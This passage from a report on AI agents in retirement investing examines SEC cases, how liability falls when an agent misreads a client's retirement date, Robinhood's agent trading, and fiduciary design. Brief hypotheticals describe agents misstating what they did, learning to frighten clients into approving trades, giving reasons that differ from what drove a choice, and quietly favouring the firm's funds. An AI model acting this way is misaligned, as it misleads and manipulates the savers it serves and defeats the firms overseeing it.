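return with cash = (0.9 × 6%) + (0.1 × 0.5%) = 5.45%

In the first year the client earns $5,450 instead of the $6,000 a fully invested account would have earned. After 25 years with no further contributions, the account holds about $377,000 instead of $429,000, a difference of $52,000.

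That comparison overstates the cost of holding cash because the fully invested account takes more risk. If the $10,000 had gone into short-term bonds returning 3%, the whole account would earn 5.7% and reach about $400,000. Compared with that account, holding cash costs $250 in the first year and about $23,000 over 25 years. A client who compared only advisory fees would not see this cost.

In the two cases from August 2025, human advisers did the steering. The SEC (2025) found that from August 2020 to December 2023, Vanguard Advisers gave its staff bonuses, raises and sometimes promotions for persuading clients to join or stay in its paid advice programme. Vanguard mentioned a discretionary bonus in one disclosure document but stated in two others that the advisers received no additional compensation. InvestmentNews' *SEC orders Vanguard, Empower to pay more than $25M* reported that Vanguard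 assessed the advisers partly on enrolment counts and retention rates.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Empower Advisory Group, LLC* (2025) concerned workers in state and local government retirement plans, which ERISA does not cover. These savers depended on other laws, including those the SEC enforces. Empower's advisers entered each worker's details into a program, which projected retirement income under the worker's current strategy and under a recommended one. Workers could carry out the recommendation themselves, choose a target-date fund or pay Empower to manage the account.

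Some of the advisers had a target for bringing assets into the paid service, and this target made up 25% to 35% of their annual performance goals. Some advisers described only the drawbacks of the cheaper options or never mentioned other options. Some told workers that they were salaried fiduciaries who earned no commission, and a few said that enrolment would not affect the adviser's pay. The target bonus was about $11,500 on a typical salary of $60,000 to $90,000, so it didn't take a large incentive to lead to this conduct.

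The conflict entered the conversation after the program had finished its calculation, as it could with a chatbot that explains a certified calculator's results.

Empower lengthened its disclosures with each revision but never plainly stated that some advisers were rewarded for enrolling workers in the paid service. In one version, it said only that representatives "may be indirectly compensated". The SEC also charged Empower's broker under Regulation Best Interest because its policies did not reduce the conflict. Empower has since removed the target and introduced an algorithmic tool to help workers decide whether the managed account is worth paying for. Empower also has a conflict of interest in offering this tool, because it earns more when workers choose the managed account.

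### False claims about AI

Delphia, a robo-adviser based in Toronto, told clients that it used machine learning on their personal data to predict which companies would succeed. The SEC (2024) found that it had no such capability. According to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024), Delphia admitted in July 2021, after SEC examiners noticed the claims, that it had not used any client data and had no algorithm for doing so. It corrected its official brochure the next month, but it repeated the claims in emails, press releases and social media posts until August 2023.

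Global Predictions advertised forecasts driven by expert AI, a claim the SEC found to be false. The firm also called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support this. According to Mayer Brown, the firm's chatbot only communicated recommendations and did not generate them.

In its contract, the firm denied giving financial or investment advice, although it was a registered adviser that recommended investment allocations. It also disclaimed all liability. The SEC objected to both terms, so a company that registers as an adviser and offers an AI agent can't rely on the sort of disclaimer that a general chatbot's developer might use.

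Mayer Brown read both cases as applying the old principle that advisers must do what they say, not a new legal theory. Both firms had exaggerated their use of AI. A firm that does use an AI agent may be more tempted to exaggerate the role of its human staff, for example by advertising that professionals review every trade when they review one in fifty. The same provisions would apply to that claim.

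### Errors inside the model

The SEC has also punished institutional money managers over faulty quantitative models. In 2011 it charged AXA Rosenberg over a coding error that disabled part of a model's risk controls. An employee discovered the error in 2009, but a senior figure told colleagues to keep quiet about it, and the firm blamed poor results on other causes. The firm agreed to pay $217 million to clients and a $25 million penalty.

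Two Sigma, a large quantitative manager, settled in January 2025. Its staff knew by March 2019 that some of its models were vulnerable to unauthorised changes, but the firm did not address this until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee altered more than a dozen models, leading the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made. Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties and had repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

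These two cases are closer than the AI-claims cases to what could go wrong with an agent, because the faults changed the investments themselves. The SEC punished AXA Rosenberg for hiding a known error and Two Sigma for leaving a known weakness in place for more than four years, not simply for having imperfect models. A deployer would be in a similar position if it learned that its agent was using the wrong retirement dates and waited until the next scheduled release to fix the problem.

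### What examiners look for

SEC examiners visit advisers and review their work without necessarily accusing them of anything. When they find problems, they usually send the firm a private deficiency letter and expect it to fix the problems. An examination can lead to enforcement if the firm promises corrections and doesn't complete them, as happened with Delphia.

In November 2021 the examiners published their findings on advisers that gave advice electronically. Nearly all of the firms had received a deficiency letter, most often for problems with compliance programmes, portfolio management and advertising. Many firms had not tested whether their platforms' advice matched clients' objectives, and some relied on very few facts about each client.

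Those last two findings concern the quality of advice, which the enforcement cases rarely address. They also resemble the weaknesses that Ross and Lo, among others, later measured in language models.

The SEC began asking advisers about their use of AI in late 2023, according to Mayer Brown, and made emerging technology, including AI, a main focus of its 2024 examinations. The examination division's priorities for fiscal 2026, published in November 2025, included checking whether firms described their AI accurately, whether they supervised its use adequately, and whether automated tools produced recommendations consistent with investors' profiles or stated strategies. An examiner could apply the last check to an agent by comparing a sample of client files with the portfolios the agent chose.

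### Bad advice, honestly described

None of the nine cases in the table required the SEC to show that a particular client's portfolio was unsuitable. Disclosure cases are easier to prove. If a firm's website promises daily scans but its code runs them every other day, the documents are almost enough to prove the case. The SEC would probably need expert witnesses to prove that holding 70% in stocks was careless for a 50-year-old, and the firm could find its own experts to disagree.

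The SEC does consider the substance of advice. Schwab's fault was partly in how it built the portfolios, and truthful disclosure might well have driven clients away. The order against SoFi includes the firm's failure to consider taxes. But in each case the SEC tied its complaint about the portfolio to something the firm had concealed, and it has not needed to decide how good an automated portfolio must be.

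An AI agent could make that decision harder to avoid. Suppose a firm prominently warns clients that its agent may move 30% of their savings between stocks and bonds if they change one answer about risk. The warning is accurate, the firm earns nothing from the move, and its compliance manual describes the behaviour correctly. The advice could still fall short of the duty of care, but none of these cases establishes how much advice can shift in response to a small change in a client's answers before it does.

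Avoiding tests is a poor defence, because the compliance rule requires policies reasonably designed to prevent violations and examiners have already criticised robo-advisers that did not check their advice. Thorough testing would create a record of every weakness found, which could become evidence against the firm, as Schwab's own analyses did. The safer course is still to test the agent for weaknesses and fix them quickly, which Two Sigma failed to do.

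Agents can also make false statements that nobody at the firm wrote or approved, a problem that did not arise with the older software. Wealthfront's false statement about wash sales was in a document that an employee could have checked against the code, but a language model can generate a different description of itself in every conversation. One saver might be told that the agent has compared every fund in the plan when it has looked at five. Under section 206(2), the argument would probably be about whether the firm had taken reasonable care to prevent such statements, which would be hard to show if the firm had never read its agent's conversations.

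Because all of these firms settled, no court examined the SEC's reasoning in their cases. The orders are good evidence of what the agency will pursue, but another firm could contest that reasoning in court.

### What clients recovered

Wealthfront and Hedgeable paid their penalties to the US Treasury, while Betterment and Empower paid into funds for affected clients. Schwab's settlement was also for the clients it had harmed. Several of the orders, including Betterment's, bar the firm from using its penalty to reduce any damages investors win in a private suit over the same conduct.

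Such suits can be hard to win. Clients of Schwab's robo-adviser claimed in a class action that holding excess cash had cost them as much as $500 million in missed gains. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in June 2022, at about the time of the SEC settlement, InvestmentNews reported. The judge ruled that the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act barred the court from hearing the complaint. The act blocks many large class actions that allege, under state law, misstatements or omissions connected with securities trades. The ruling did not decide whether the cash allocations had breached any duty to the clients.

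## Who answers when an agent causes a loss

An SEC settlement may pay an affected client nothing. To recover a loss, a saver needs a defendant who owed her a duty, a court or arbitrator that will hear the claim, and a remedy large enough to cover the loss. The agent cannot be the defendant because software is not a legal person and has no assets, so if no person or company is liable, the saver bears the loss.

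Suppose a 60-year-old plans to retire at 65 and has $100,000 in a bond fund. She asks an AI agent to keep the money in investments that suit her retirement date. The agent misreads the date, sells the bond fund and buys a volatile technology stock fund. A year later the stock fund has fallen by 35%, while the bond fund has gained 3%. She has $65,000 instead of $103,000, so the error has cost her $38,000. Her chance of recovering it depends heavily on who provided the agent and what kind of account held the money.

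### Software is not an agent in the legal sense

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for someone else, called the principal, and owes the principal fiduciary duties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, reports an apparent consensus that AI agents do not owe these duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that courts often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this view with "at present" and cites only one article in support, so the position could change.

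The developer usually isn't the saver's agent either. Under the Restatement, agency requires both parties to agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A company that sells access to a language model has typically agreed to supply a tool, not to look after anyone's savings. The saver can instruct the software but doesn't control the company. A company that promised to manage her portfolio would be in a different position, whatever its contract called the relationship, because courts look at what the parties agreed to do.

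A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal meant. If a human agent had carelessly misread the retirement date, the saver could sue the agent for breach of duty. When software makes the same mistake, she has to find a company that itself owed her a duty.

Treating the software as her agent would not solve this problem, because an agent's authorised acts bind the principal. The software's trades generally bind her already. Federal law on electronic signatures lets software make a contract if its actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind, so she normally can't cancel the purchase of the stock fund because she never saw the order.

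Kolt uses agency law mainly to consider how lawmakers should divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Under ordinary agency rules, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much the principal controls the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that, under this test, operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it.

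In the bond fund case, the deployer could have checked the retirement date in ordinary code, and the developer could have trained the model to ask about it. The saver could have stopped the trade only if the agent had shown it to her first. A start-up might be able to pay her $38,000, but if the same error affected 10,000 similar accounts, the total would be $380 million.

The Restatement also makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design and deploy AI. But that liability covers only foreseeable harm, and a developer could argue that a particular error was unforeseeable. Agency law also requires more care from specialists. Kolt worries that applying that standard to AI could discourage large developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies with fewer resources.

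These are proposals for how the law should work. A court hearing the saver's case today would first ask whether a company had taken on a regulated role, such as adviser, broker or plan fiduciary, and her remedy would depend on that role.

### When an adviser or broker runs the agent

A registered adviser that runs its own agent owes the saver a duty of care and cannot blame the software for a breach. The SEC can penalise the firm, but the saver's rights under the Advisers Act are narrow.

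In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder accused a property trust's adviser of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Act does not let private investors sue for damages. A client may only ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and order the return of the fees, less the value of any service received. The Court excluded any fall in the value of the investments from this remedy. If the saver paid a 0.5% fee on her $100,000, she could recover at most about $500 under the Act, though she lost $38,000.

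She would do better under state law, where she could claim for negligence, breach of contract or breach of fiduciary duty and seek the whole loss. She would still have to show that the firm was at fault, for example because it had never tested how the agent handled retirement dates. A federal securities fraud claim is a poor alternative, because she would have to prove that someone meant to deceive her or was reckless. LexBlog notes that intent is hard to analyse when no individual formed it.

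If a broker runs the agent and the agent recommends the trade, Regulation Best Interest applies. When the SEC adopted the rule, it stated that the rule gives customers no right to sue. Customers usually bring their claims in FINRA's arbitration system, where they can argue negligence and cite the rule violation as evidence. Many investment advisers' contracts also require arbitration, through a private provider.

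Arbitration is generally quicker and cheaper than court, but the loser has very limited grounds for appeal. FINRA publishes awards, but its arbitrators seldom have to explain them. They could therefore decide hundreds of savers' cases about AI agents without establishing what the duty of care requires of an agent.

An adviser that compensates the saver can try to recover the money from the model's developer. But their contract may cap that claim at the fees the adviser has paid for the model, so the adviser could bear most of the cost of a fault in software it did not build. This gives the adviser a good reason to test the model before using it.

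### When the agent comes with a workplace plan

ERISA gives the saver a much stronger remedy if the money is in a 401(k) plan. Section 409 makes a fiduciary who breaches a duty personally liable to restore the plan's losses and hand over any profit made by using plan assets. The saver, the Department of Labor or another plan fiduciary can sue.

In *LaRue v. DeWolff, Boberg & Associates* (2008), a worker alleged that his plan had failed to change his investments as he instructed, costing him about $150,000. The Supreme Court held that he could sue under ERISA even though the loss affected only his own account. If a vendor manages the 60-year-old's account and its agent buys the stock fund because of the vendor's carelessness, the vendor must restore the $38,000. If the stock fund had outperformed the bond fund, she would have had no loss to recover, even if the vendor had been careless.

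Section 409 applies to individuals as well as companies. An employee who sits on the plan committee may have to pay personally if the committee chose the vendor carelessly and workers lost money as a result. Employers often buy insurance against this. The bond that ERISA requires covers fraud and dishonesty but not carelessness.

Section 405 makes one fiduciary liable for another's breach if it:

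- knowingly takes part in the breach or helps to conceal it
- makes the breach possible by failing in its own duties
- learns of the breach and does not make reasonable efforts to remedy it

Suppose the vendor tells the committee in March that the agent has been misreading retirement dates, and the committee lets the agent keep trading until the next meeting in June. The committee could share liability for the losses from those three months.

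Under Section 404(c), a fiduciary is not liable for losses that result from a worker's exercise of control over their own investments, provided the plan offers a broad range of investments and enough information to choose among them. The employer must still choose and monitor the funds on the menu prudently. When an AI agent manages the account, it is difficult to determine how much control the worker has exercised.

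DOL's regulation under section 404(c), which predates AI agents, gives the example of a plan that lets workers choose among three reputable investment managers. One worker's manager later loses money through imprudence. The manager is liable, because its imprudence was not a direct or necessary result of the worker's choice. The employer is not liable for the manager's mistake, but it must consider the mistake when deciding whether to keep offering that manager. The same reasoning should apply if the manager uses an AI agent to choose the investments.

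The vendor has a better defence if the agent only recommends the trade and the saver taps "approve", because the vendor can argue that she directed the purchase herself. She can reply that she approved it only because the agent told her that the fund suited someone retiring in five years. A court would probably look at what her screen showed. The vendor's defence would be stronger if the screen prominently warned that the fund could fall by 40% than if it merely offered to "update your portfolio".

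In another of the regulation's examples, the plan gives a worker complete freedom to appoint a manager, and the employer has no duty to assess whether that manager is suitable. A worker who gives an outside agent her 401(k) password is in a similar position, except that plans don't normally authorise this. The agent's operator may still be a fiduciary, but the worker would first have to find it and prove its role. A plan provider that refunds unauthorised transactions might refuse to refund hers because she shared the password.

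ERISA gives workers much less recourse against a developer that is not a fiduciary. In *Mertens v. Hewitt Associates* (1993), workers sued a pension plan's actuary, whose outdated assumptions had allegedly left the plan short of money. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERISA does not let workers recover damages from a non-fiduciary, even one that knowingly took part in a fiduciary's breach. A company that supplies a faulty model to a plan vendor could rely on this ruling. A worker might have a claim under state law, though ERISA overrides many state claims that relate to workplace plans.

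### When a chatbot only suggests the trade

If a general chatbot suggests the stock fund and the saver places the order herself, she will have trouble recovering any of her loss. Her broker only carried out her instruction, and in a 401(k) plan, section 404(c) will usually protect the employer. The developer probably owes her no fiduciary duty unless its service meets one of the tests for advice.

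She could sue the developer for negligence, but many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no special relationship. Product liability law has a similar limit, since it mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself. She might have a claim under a state consumer protection law if the company advertised the chatbot as a reliable financial adviser. The terms of use may cap damages at what she has paid, which would be $240 after a year of a $20 monthly subscription.

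The table sets out the main claims in all four arrangements.

| Possible defendant | Duty | Claimant | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser running its own agent | Care and loyalty under the Advisers Act and state law | SEC | SEC proceeding or federal court | Penalties and surrendered profits, which may go to clients |
| | | Client | Court, or arbitration if the contract requires it | Damages under state law; contract cancelled and fees returned under the Advisers Act |
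| Broker running its own agent | Regulation Best Interest, FINRA rules and state law | Customer; the SEC and FINRA can also act | Usually FINRA arbitration for the customer | Damages for negligence or breach of contract; penalties in a regulator's case |
| Vendor of a plan-provided agent, if a fiduciary | Prudence and loyalty under ERISA | Worker, DOL or another fiduciary | Federal court, or arbitration for some private claims | Losses restored to the plan and profits surrendered |
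| Employer or plan committee | Prudent choice and monitoring of the vendor and the menu | Worker, DOL or another fiduciary | Federal court, or arbitration for some private claims | Losses caused by its own breach, or by another's where section 405 applies |
| Developer of a general chatbot | Contract, consumer law and perhaps negligence | User; state authorities under consumer law | Court or arbitration, depending on the terms | Damages, often capped by the terms |
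| Operator of a customer-connected agent | Contract and perhaps negligence; fiduciary duty **unsettled** | User; the SEC if the operator is an unregistered adviser or broker | Court or arbitration, depending on the terms | Damages if a duty exists, possibly capped |
| Broker hosting a customer-connected agent | Proper handling of orders; wider duties **unsettled** | Customer | Usually FINRA arbitration | Damages for a mishandled order; probably none for the agent's choice of fund |

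A saver who opened an IRA on her own has to rely on the remedies listed for advisers, brokers and developers, because section 409 does not protect her account and the tax code's excise tax goes to the government. Workplace plans may require arbitration, though several federal appeals courts have refused to enforce clauses that would stop workers from seeking relief for the whole plan.

### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

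Companies that are unsure of their liability often write disclaimers, but federal law limits the effect of these. Section 410 of ERISA voids contract terms that would relieve a fiduciary of its responsibilities or liability, although fiduciaries may buy insurance. Section 215 of the Advisers Act voids any term that binds a client to waive compliance with the Act, and section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act has a similar rule for brokers.

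An adviser therefore cannot escape its duty of care by making the client agree to "assume all risk" from its agent. Just including the term can be a violation if it misleads clients about their rights. In January 2022 the SEC penalised the advisory firm Comprehensive Capital Management for a liability disclaimer that could have led ordinary clients to believe they had given up their right to sue.

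These rules protect only duties that exist, so a company can cite its terms as evidence that it never took on a duty, although its conduct may contradict those terms. Under state law, many courts also refuse to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

Disclaimers are therefore most effective for companies whose fiduciary status is least certain. A term that would be void in a plan manager's contract could defeat a claim against a company that only supplied the software.

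### Robinhood's customer-connected agents

Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage platform to outside AI agents on 27 May. A customer connects an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI software use other companies' services. Compatible products include ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The agent can trade only in a dedicated account that the customer funds.

Robinhood notifies customers of every trade the agent makes, shows them a live record of its activity and lets them disconnect it with one tap. Customers can also let the agent trade without their approval. If a trade looks wrong, support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. The service began with shares and later added options and crypto.

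According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. But the account it trades in is an ordinary individual account, not an IRA, as Finder, a financial comparison site, points out. The 60-year-old could use the service for retirement savings she holds outside an IRA, or the agent could read her Robinhood IRA and suggest a trade for her to make in it herself. Robinhood's retirement accounts held about $27.4 billion at the end of March, according to The Information.

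Robinhood's terms put the risk on the customer by treating the agent's decisions as the customer's own and disclaiming any supervision. The company also does not guarantee that an agent's output is accurate or suitable. According to LexBlog, the terms suggest that the customer could even be responsible for the agent's legal violations.

The disclosures also warn that agents' strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", yet they make the customer responsible for monitoring. A customer who checks the app each evening could disconnect a faulty agent, but only after it had traded all day.

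The Information reported that Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) put the figure at more than 150,000 on 29 September, or about 0.5% of its customers. Finder later reported about 200,000 accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, an average of $8,000 per account. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. In Robinhood's own statement, that figure counts uses of its tools, including data lookups, so the number of trades must be lower.

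According to The Information, customers were mostly experimenting and had not moved their main portfolios. Some used the agents only for research, while others had several agents trade against one another to compare results.

In September, Robinhood also announced agents that customers can set up inside its own app. Customers choose from models made by OpenAI and other developers, and they must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. According to Finder, Robinhood applies the same disclaimer to these agents, and it was still introducing approvals for outside agents, which not every customer had. It is hard to say that a customer without that option chose unsupervised trading over supervised trading, although she did choose to connect the agent.

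### Could the saver recover from Robinhood?

If the 60-year-old connected an outside agent and Robinhood executed the agent's order correctly, she would probably have a weak claim against the broker, which did not choose the agent or suggest the stock fund. She would have a much better claim if Robinhood's system had bought $100,000 of the fund when the agent ordered $10,000, because brokers must handle orders properly whoever sends them.

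Her claim is stronger if she used an agent in Robinhood's app. Robinhood selected the available models, connected them to its market data and offered one of them free until the end of the year. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins's principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy applies more easily in that case. FINRA has long treated messages as more likely to be recommendations when they are more closely tailored to a particular customer. A proposal based on her holdings to sell her bond fund and buy a named stock fund is closely tailored.

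Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that acting on their suggestions is like acting on an answer from the internet or a friend. The comparison works reasonably well for a customer who gets ideas from an outside chatbot, but less well for software inside a broker's app, which can read the customer's account and place the order. A friend usually can't do either, and a broker has a financial interest in the trade.

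Even if she won, she might not recover the full $38,000. Robinhood would have notified her when the agent sold the bond fund, so an arbitrator could ask why she kept the stock fund for another year. If the arbitrator decided she should have noticed the error when the stock fund was down 10%, the award might cover only the loss up to that point. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, to which Robinhood belongs, would not cover her loss. It protects customers' cash and securities when a broker fails, but not against bad advice or falling prices.

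She could also bring a claim against the company behind the outside agent, arguing that it was an unregistered investment adviser or that it had carelessly supplied a product for managing money. The company would probably reply that it had supplied general software, which she had chosen to connect to a brokerage account. LexBlog compares this to the dispute over whether developers of crypto protocols are liable for how people use the protocols, which years of litigation have not settled.

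### Thirteen questions for the SEC

The House Democrats' letter to Atkins (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) dealt with much of this uncertainty. It is dated 23 June and has seven signatures, though the press release from Foster's office, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), names eight members. The letter does not mention Robinhood, but it repeats the wording of the company's disclaimers.

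Its 13 questions included the two about brokers' obligations and developers' registration. The members also asked what liability developers have when their agents trade for ordinary investors. They asked whether the agents, or the people who provide or control them, will have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts of interest, keep records and accept fiduciary duties.

The members also asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokerages and AI companies before the launch, given anyone formal approval, or required limits on funding and order size. They asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on false or manipulated information, and whether it needed new powers from Congress.

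The SEC had not published an answer to the letter by mid-August. As elmerdata.ai notes, the letter was a request from members of the minority party, not a subpoena. At the end of September, Roberts still described legal liability for agents' trades as unclear.

An answer from the SEC would help investors even though it could not settle every private claim. If the SEC said that an agent's operator must register as an adviser, customers suing operators under state law could define the duty much more clearly. If it said that brokers have no duty to supervise outside agents, customers would at least know that the disclaimer accurately described their protection.

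### Did the customer accept the risk?

The case for leaving the loss with the customer is strongest when she made the investment decision herself. Adults may put their savings into a single technology stock, and a broker that only executes orders does not have to stop them. A customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of a fund whenever its price falls by 2% has made a similar choice. Robinhood's separate account also limits how much money the agent can trade, unless the customer adds more.

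Making brokers responsible for every outside agent could also cause harm. A broker might ban outside agents, and some customers would then give agents their passwords. An official connection is safer, because the broker can restrict the agent to one account and the customer can cut off its access. Brokers would also pass the cost of checking agents on to customers who never use them.

However, several companies profit from the arrangement, and none has agreed to supervise it. The Information points out that Robinhood receives payment for order flow, so more trading by agents could raise its revenue even if each order earned less. Customers or outside AI companies pay to run the models that customers connect themselves. Developers collect subscription or usage fees, while the customer bears any investment loss.

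Disclosure does little to correct this if the customer cannot judge the risk. She can understand that a stock fund may fall, but she has no practical way to find out how often a model misreads a retirement date. The developer can measure that error rate, and the broker can see whether many agents are making the same unusual trade. Under Kolt's approach, their ability to prevent the harm would be a reason to hold them partly liable.

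The customer's acceptance of risk should therefore count for more when a loss comes from falling markets than when it comes from a software mistake. The 60-year-old accepted that her investments could lose value, and perhaps that the agent could make errors, but she did not decide to hold a technology fund five years before retirement. Robinhood's terms still treat that decision as hers, and an arbitrator may well agree if she connected the agent herself.

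## Building and testing an agent to a fiduciary standard

Testing whether an agent is loyal is harder than testing whether it reads retirement dates correctly. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that training, checklists and monitoring can support care, but that nobody can audit loyalty from outcomes the way they can audit accuracy. Whether that is right depends on what loyalty consists of, which legal scholars dispute.

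### Motive or conduct

The legal scholar Lionel Smith thinks loyalty depends on a fiduciary's reasons. In *Loyalty*, he argues that fiduciaries may use their powers only in what they believe to be the client's best interests. He explains in *Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?* (2024) that a court can set aside a decision if it was made disloyally. In *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* (2024), he adds that the court has to inquire into the decision-maker's state of mind to determine whether it was.

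Taken literally, this means a language model can be neither loyal nor disloyal. Courts have no method for examining a model's state of mind, and Pawar and colleagues found that a model's stated reasons often differ from the facts that drove its choice. A court would have to ask why the people behind the agent chose its model, fund menu and instructions.

Lionel Smith's explanation of the conflict rules suits AI better. He points out that even honest people cannot know exactly what influenced their decisions. The law therefore bars fiduciaries from acting where another interest might distract them, whether or not it does. A firm that cannot tell why its agent picked a fund has the same reason to remove conflicts of interest before the agent acts.

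Stephen Smith took the opposite view in *The Deed Not the Motive* (2024). He argued that the law should require fiduciaries to carry out the task they took on, but not to do it loyally.

In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) also focuses on conduct, but explains the duty through incentives. The law lets the expert act and lets the client challenge the decision afterwards, so the threat of liability gives the expert a reason to meet the duty.

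That threat cannot deter software, but it can deter the firm. Suppose a firm's agent favours in-house funds, earning the firm an extra $500,000 and losing its clients $300,000. If the firm only had to compensate them, it would still be $200,000 ahead. Courts can instead order it to surrender the whole gain, which in Sitkoff's view encourages fiduciaries to disclose a conflict before acting on it. Even this is a weak deterrent if clients rarely discover the favouritism. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected cost of surrendering $500,000 is $50,000. Sitkoff mentions punitive damages as a remedy for secret profits, and regular testing would also help by making discovery more likely.

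The two views differ most over unintended bias. Suppose training has biased a model toward the firm's funds without the staff knowing. On Lionel Smith's account, nobody has used a power for a bad reason, although the firm would still have to give up any unauthorised profit. On Sitkoff's account, excusing the firm would reward it for not looking for the bias. Sitkoff's focus on conduct is more useful when the firm running the agent owes the duty itself, because the firm can measure and change what the agent does. Motive still matters if, for example, a manager has emailed the engineers asking them to promote in-house funds.

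### Putting the duty on companies

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) argues that chatbots designed to seem like trusted advisers should meet a fiduciary standard. Erickson answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, and tools owe nobody loyalty, by arguing that a chatbot simulates an adviser's role and that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. The chatbots would have to put users' interests above keeping them engaged, protect private information, and disclose conflicts of interest or refuse to advise where a conflict is serious enough.

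The paper presents an argument without an experiment, and it leaves open how far a chatbot should overrule its user. Erickson generally prefers warnings to refusals. If a 58-year-old wanted to take $40,000 out of a traditional IRA to renovate her kitchen, an agent built this way would explain that waiting until she was 59½ would save her $4,000 in extra tax, then follow her instruction if she still wanted the money.

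In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) makes a moral argument that a company's duties to users depend on what it controls. A company that sets a model's training objectives owes users loyalty in how it sets them, and a company that controls monitoring and updates owes users care and good faith. Lange does not present these duties as current law.

### Six design steps for one saver

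*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes a procedure for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI system. The order of the steps matters because each answer depends on earlier ones. Benthall and Shekman warn that following the procedure may be necessary for compliance but never guarantees it.

Suppose a 58-year-old engineer has $300,000 in a 401(k) plan and intends to retire at 66. A vendor that is a plan fiduciary uses an AI agent to manage her account.

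| Step | Question for the designer | Answer in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the system for, and which rules apply? | Investing a workplace retirement account under ERISA |
| Identification | Whose interests must it serve? | Hers, those of anyone who would inherit the account, and those of the plan's other workers |
| Assessment | What are those interests, and how does the designer know? | Reliable income from age 66, judged from her answers, her records and investment theory |
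| Aggregation | What happens when those interests conflict? | A fixed rule for sharing trades and prices among workers |
| Loyalty | Does the system pursue those interests and no others? | No reward for choosing funds that pay the vendor more |
| Care | Does the system meet the standard of skill for this job? | Tested questions, checks on key facts and limits on trading |

People often hire advisers because they don't act in their own best interests, so it is hard to assess the engineer's interests from her behaviour. If she sold all her stock funds in the last crash, a model trained on her behaviour might infer that she wants to sell in the next one.

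Impatience creates a similar problem. Suppose her spending suggests that she values $100 next year as much as $90 today. A model that applied this rate over the eight years to her retirement would value $100 at 66 as follows:

$100 × 0.9⁸ = $43

An agent that copied a client's impatience would advise her to save too little. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a fiduciary adviser may need to be more patient than the client. They also advise against updating the model's objective continuously from live behaviour, because the system could influence the behaviour it learns from. An agent might learn, for instance, that frightening messages make clients approve trades faster.

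Legal standards can make a client's interests easier to assess. Under the prudent investor rule for trustees, modern portfolio theory largely defines those interests, so the designer does not have to infer everything from data. But a general standard may not reflect real differences between clients.

For loyalty, Benthall and Shekman combine a general rule against conflicts with rules specific to the context. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) suggests two such rules: keeping measures of user engagement out of the advice objective, and limiting the menu to suitable, cost-effective products. The designer also has to check the deployer's hidden instructions because, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) points out, an agent can be helpful to its user and still be disloyal.

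Care includes checking what the model assumes when a client's information is thin. Benthall and Shekman explain this with Bayes' rule:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten clients needs their money within five years, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The engineer mentions that she is "winding down at work". If clients who need the money soon are nine times as likely to say this as other clients, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If both groups say it equally often, the estimate stays at 10%, which is just the starting assumption. A careful designer would check the one-in-ten figure and have the agent ask her when she needs the money.

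### Many clients, one agent

The vendor serves thousands of workers besides the engineer, and their interests can conflict. Suppose the agent sells a thinly traded bond fund for 5,000 of them. The first orders get $20.00 a share and the last get $19.60. If the software always starts with the largest accounts, savers with the smallest accounts get a price 2% lower every time.

Lionel Smith notes that a conflict between two clients is as serious in law as a conflict with the fiduciary's own interests, even though the fiduciary gains nothing from it. A firm with thousands of clients cannot avoid all such conflicts. No voting rule combines people's preferences perfectly, because with three or more options, any rule for choosing a winner either lets one person decide or can reward people for misstating what they want.

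Benthall and Shekman draw on trust law's duty of impartiality. It allows unequal results but forbids a fiduciary to let favouritism or self-interest affect how it balances its clients' interests. In the bond fund example, the vendor could combine the orders and give everyone the average price.

A model update can raise a similar conflict. Suppose a new version misreads fewer retirement dates overall but misreads more of the dates that workers give in Spanish. Lower running costs would not justify the update. The vendor could keep the old version for Spanish speakers, or add a check in ordinary code that asks every worker to confirm the date.

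### Recognising a breach and avoiding one

In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) ran an early test of whether models can recognise a breach of fiduciary duty. Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned such a breach, and selected the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duties most. Nay then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to break each opinion into steps, recording the circumstances, what someone did and whether the court viewed it favourably. Filtering out unreliable results left just over 500 opinions, with a median of seven steps each. One concerned M&T Bank's use of its own funds in its workers' 401(k) plan.

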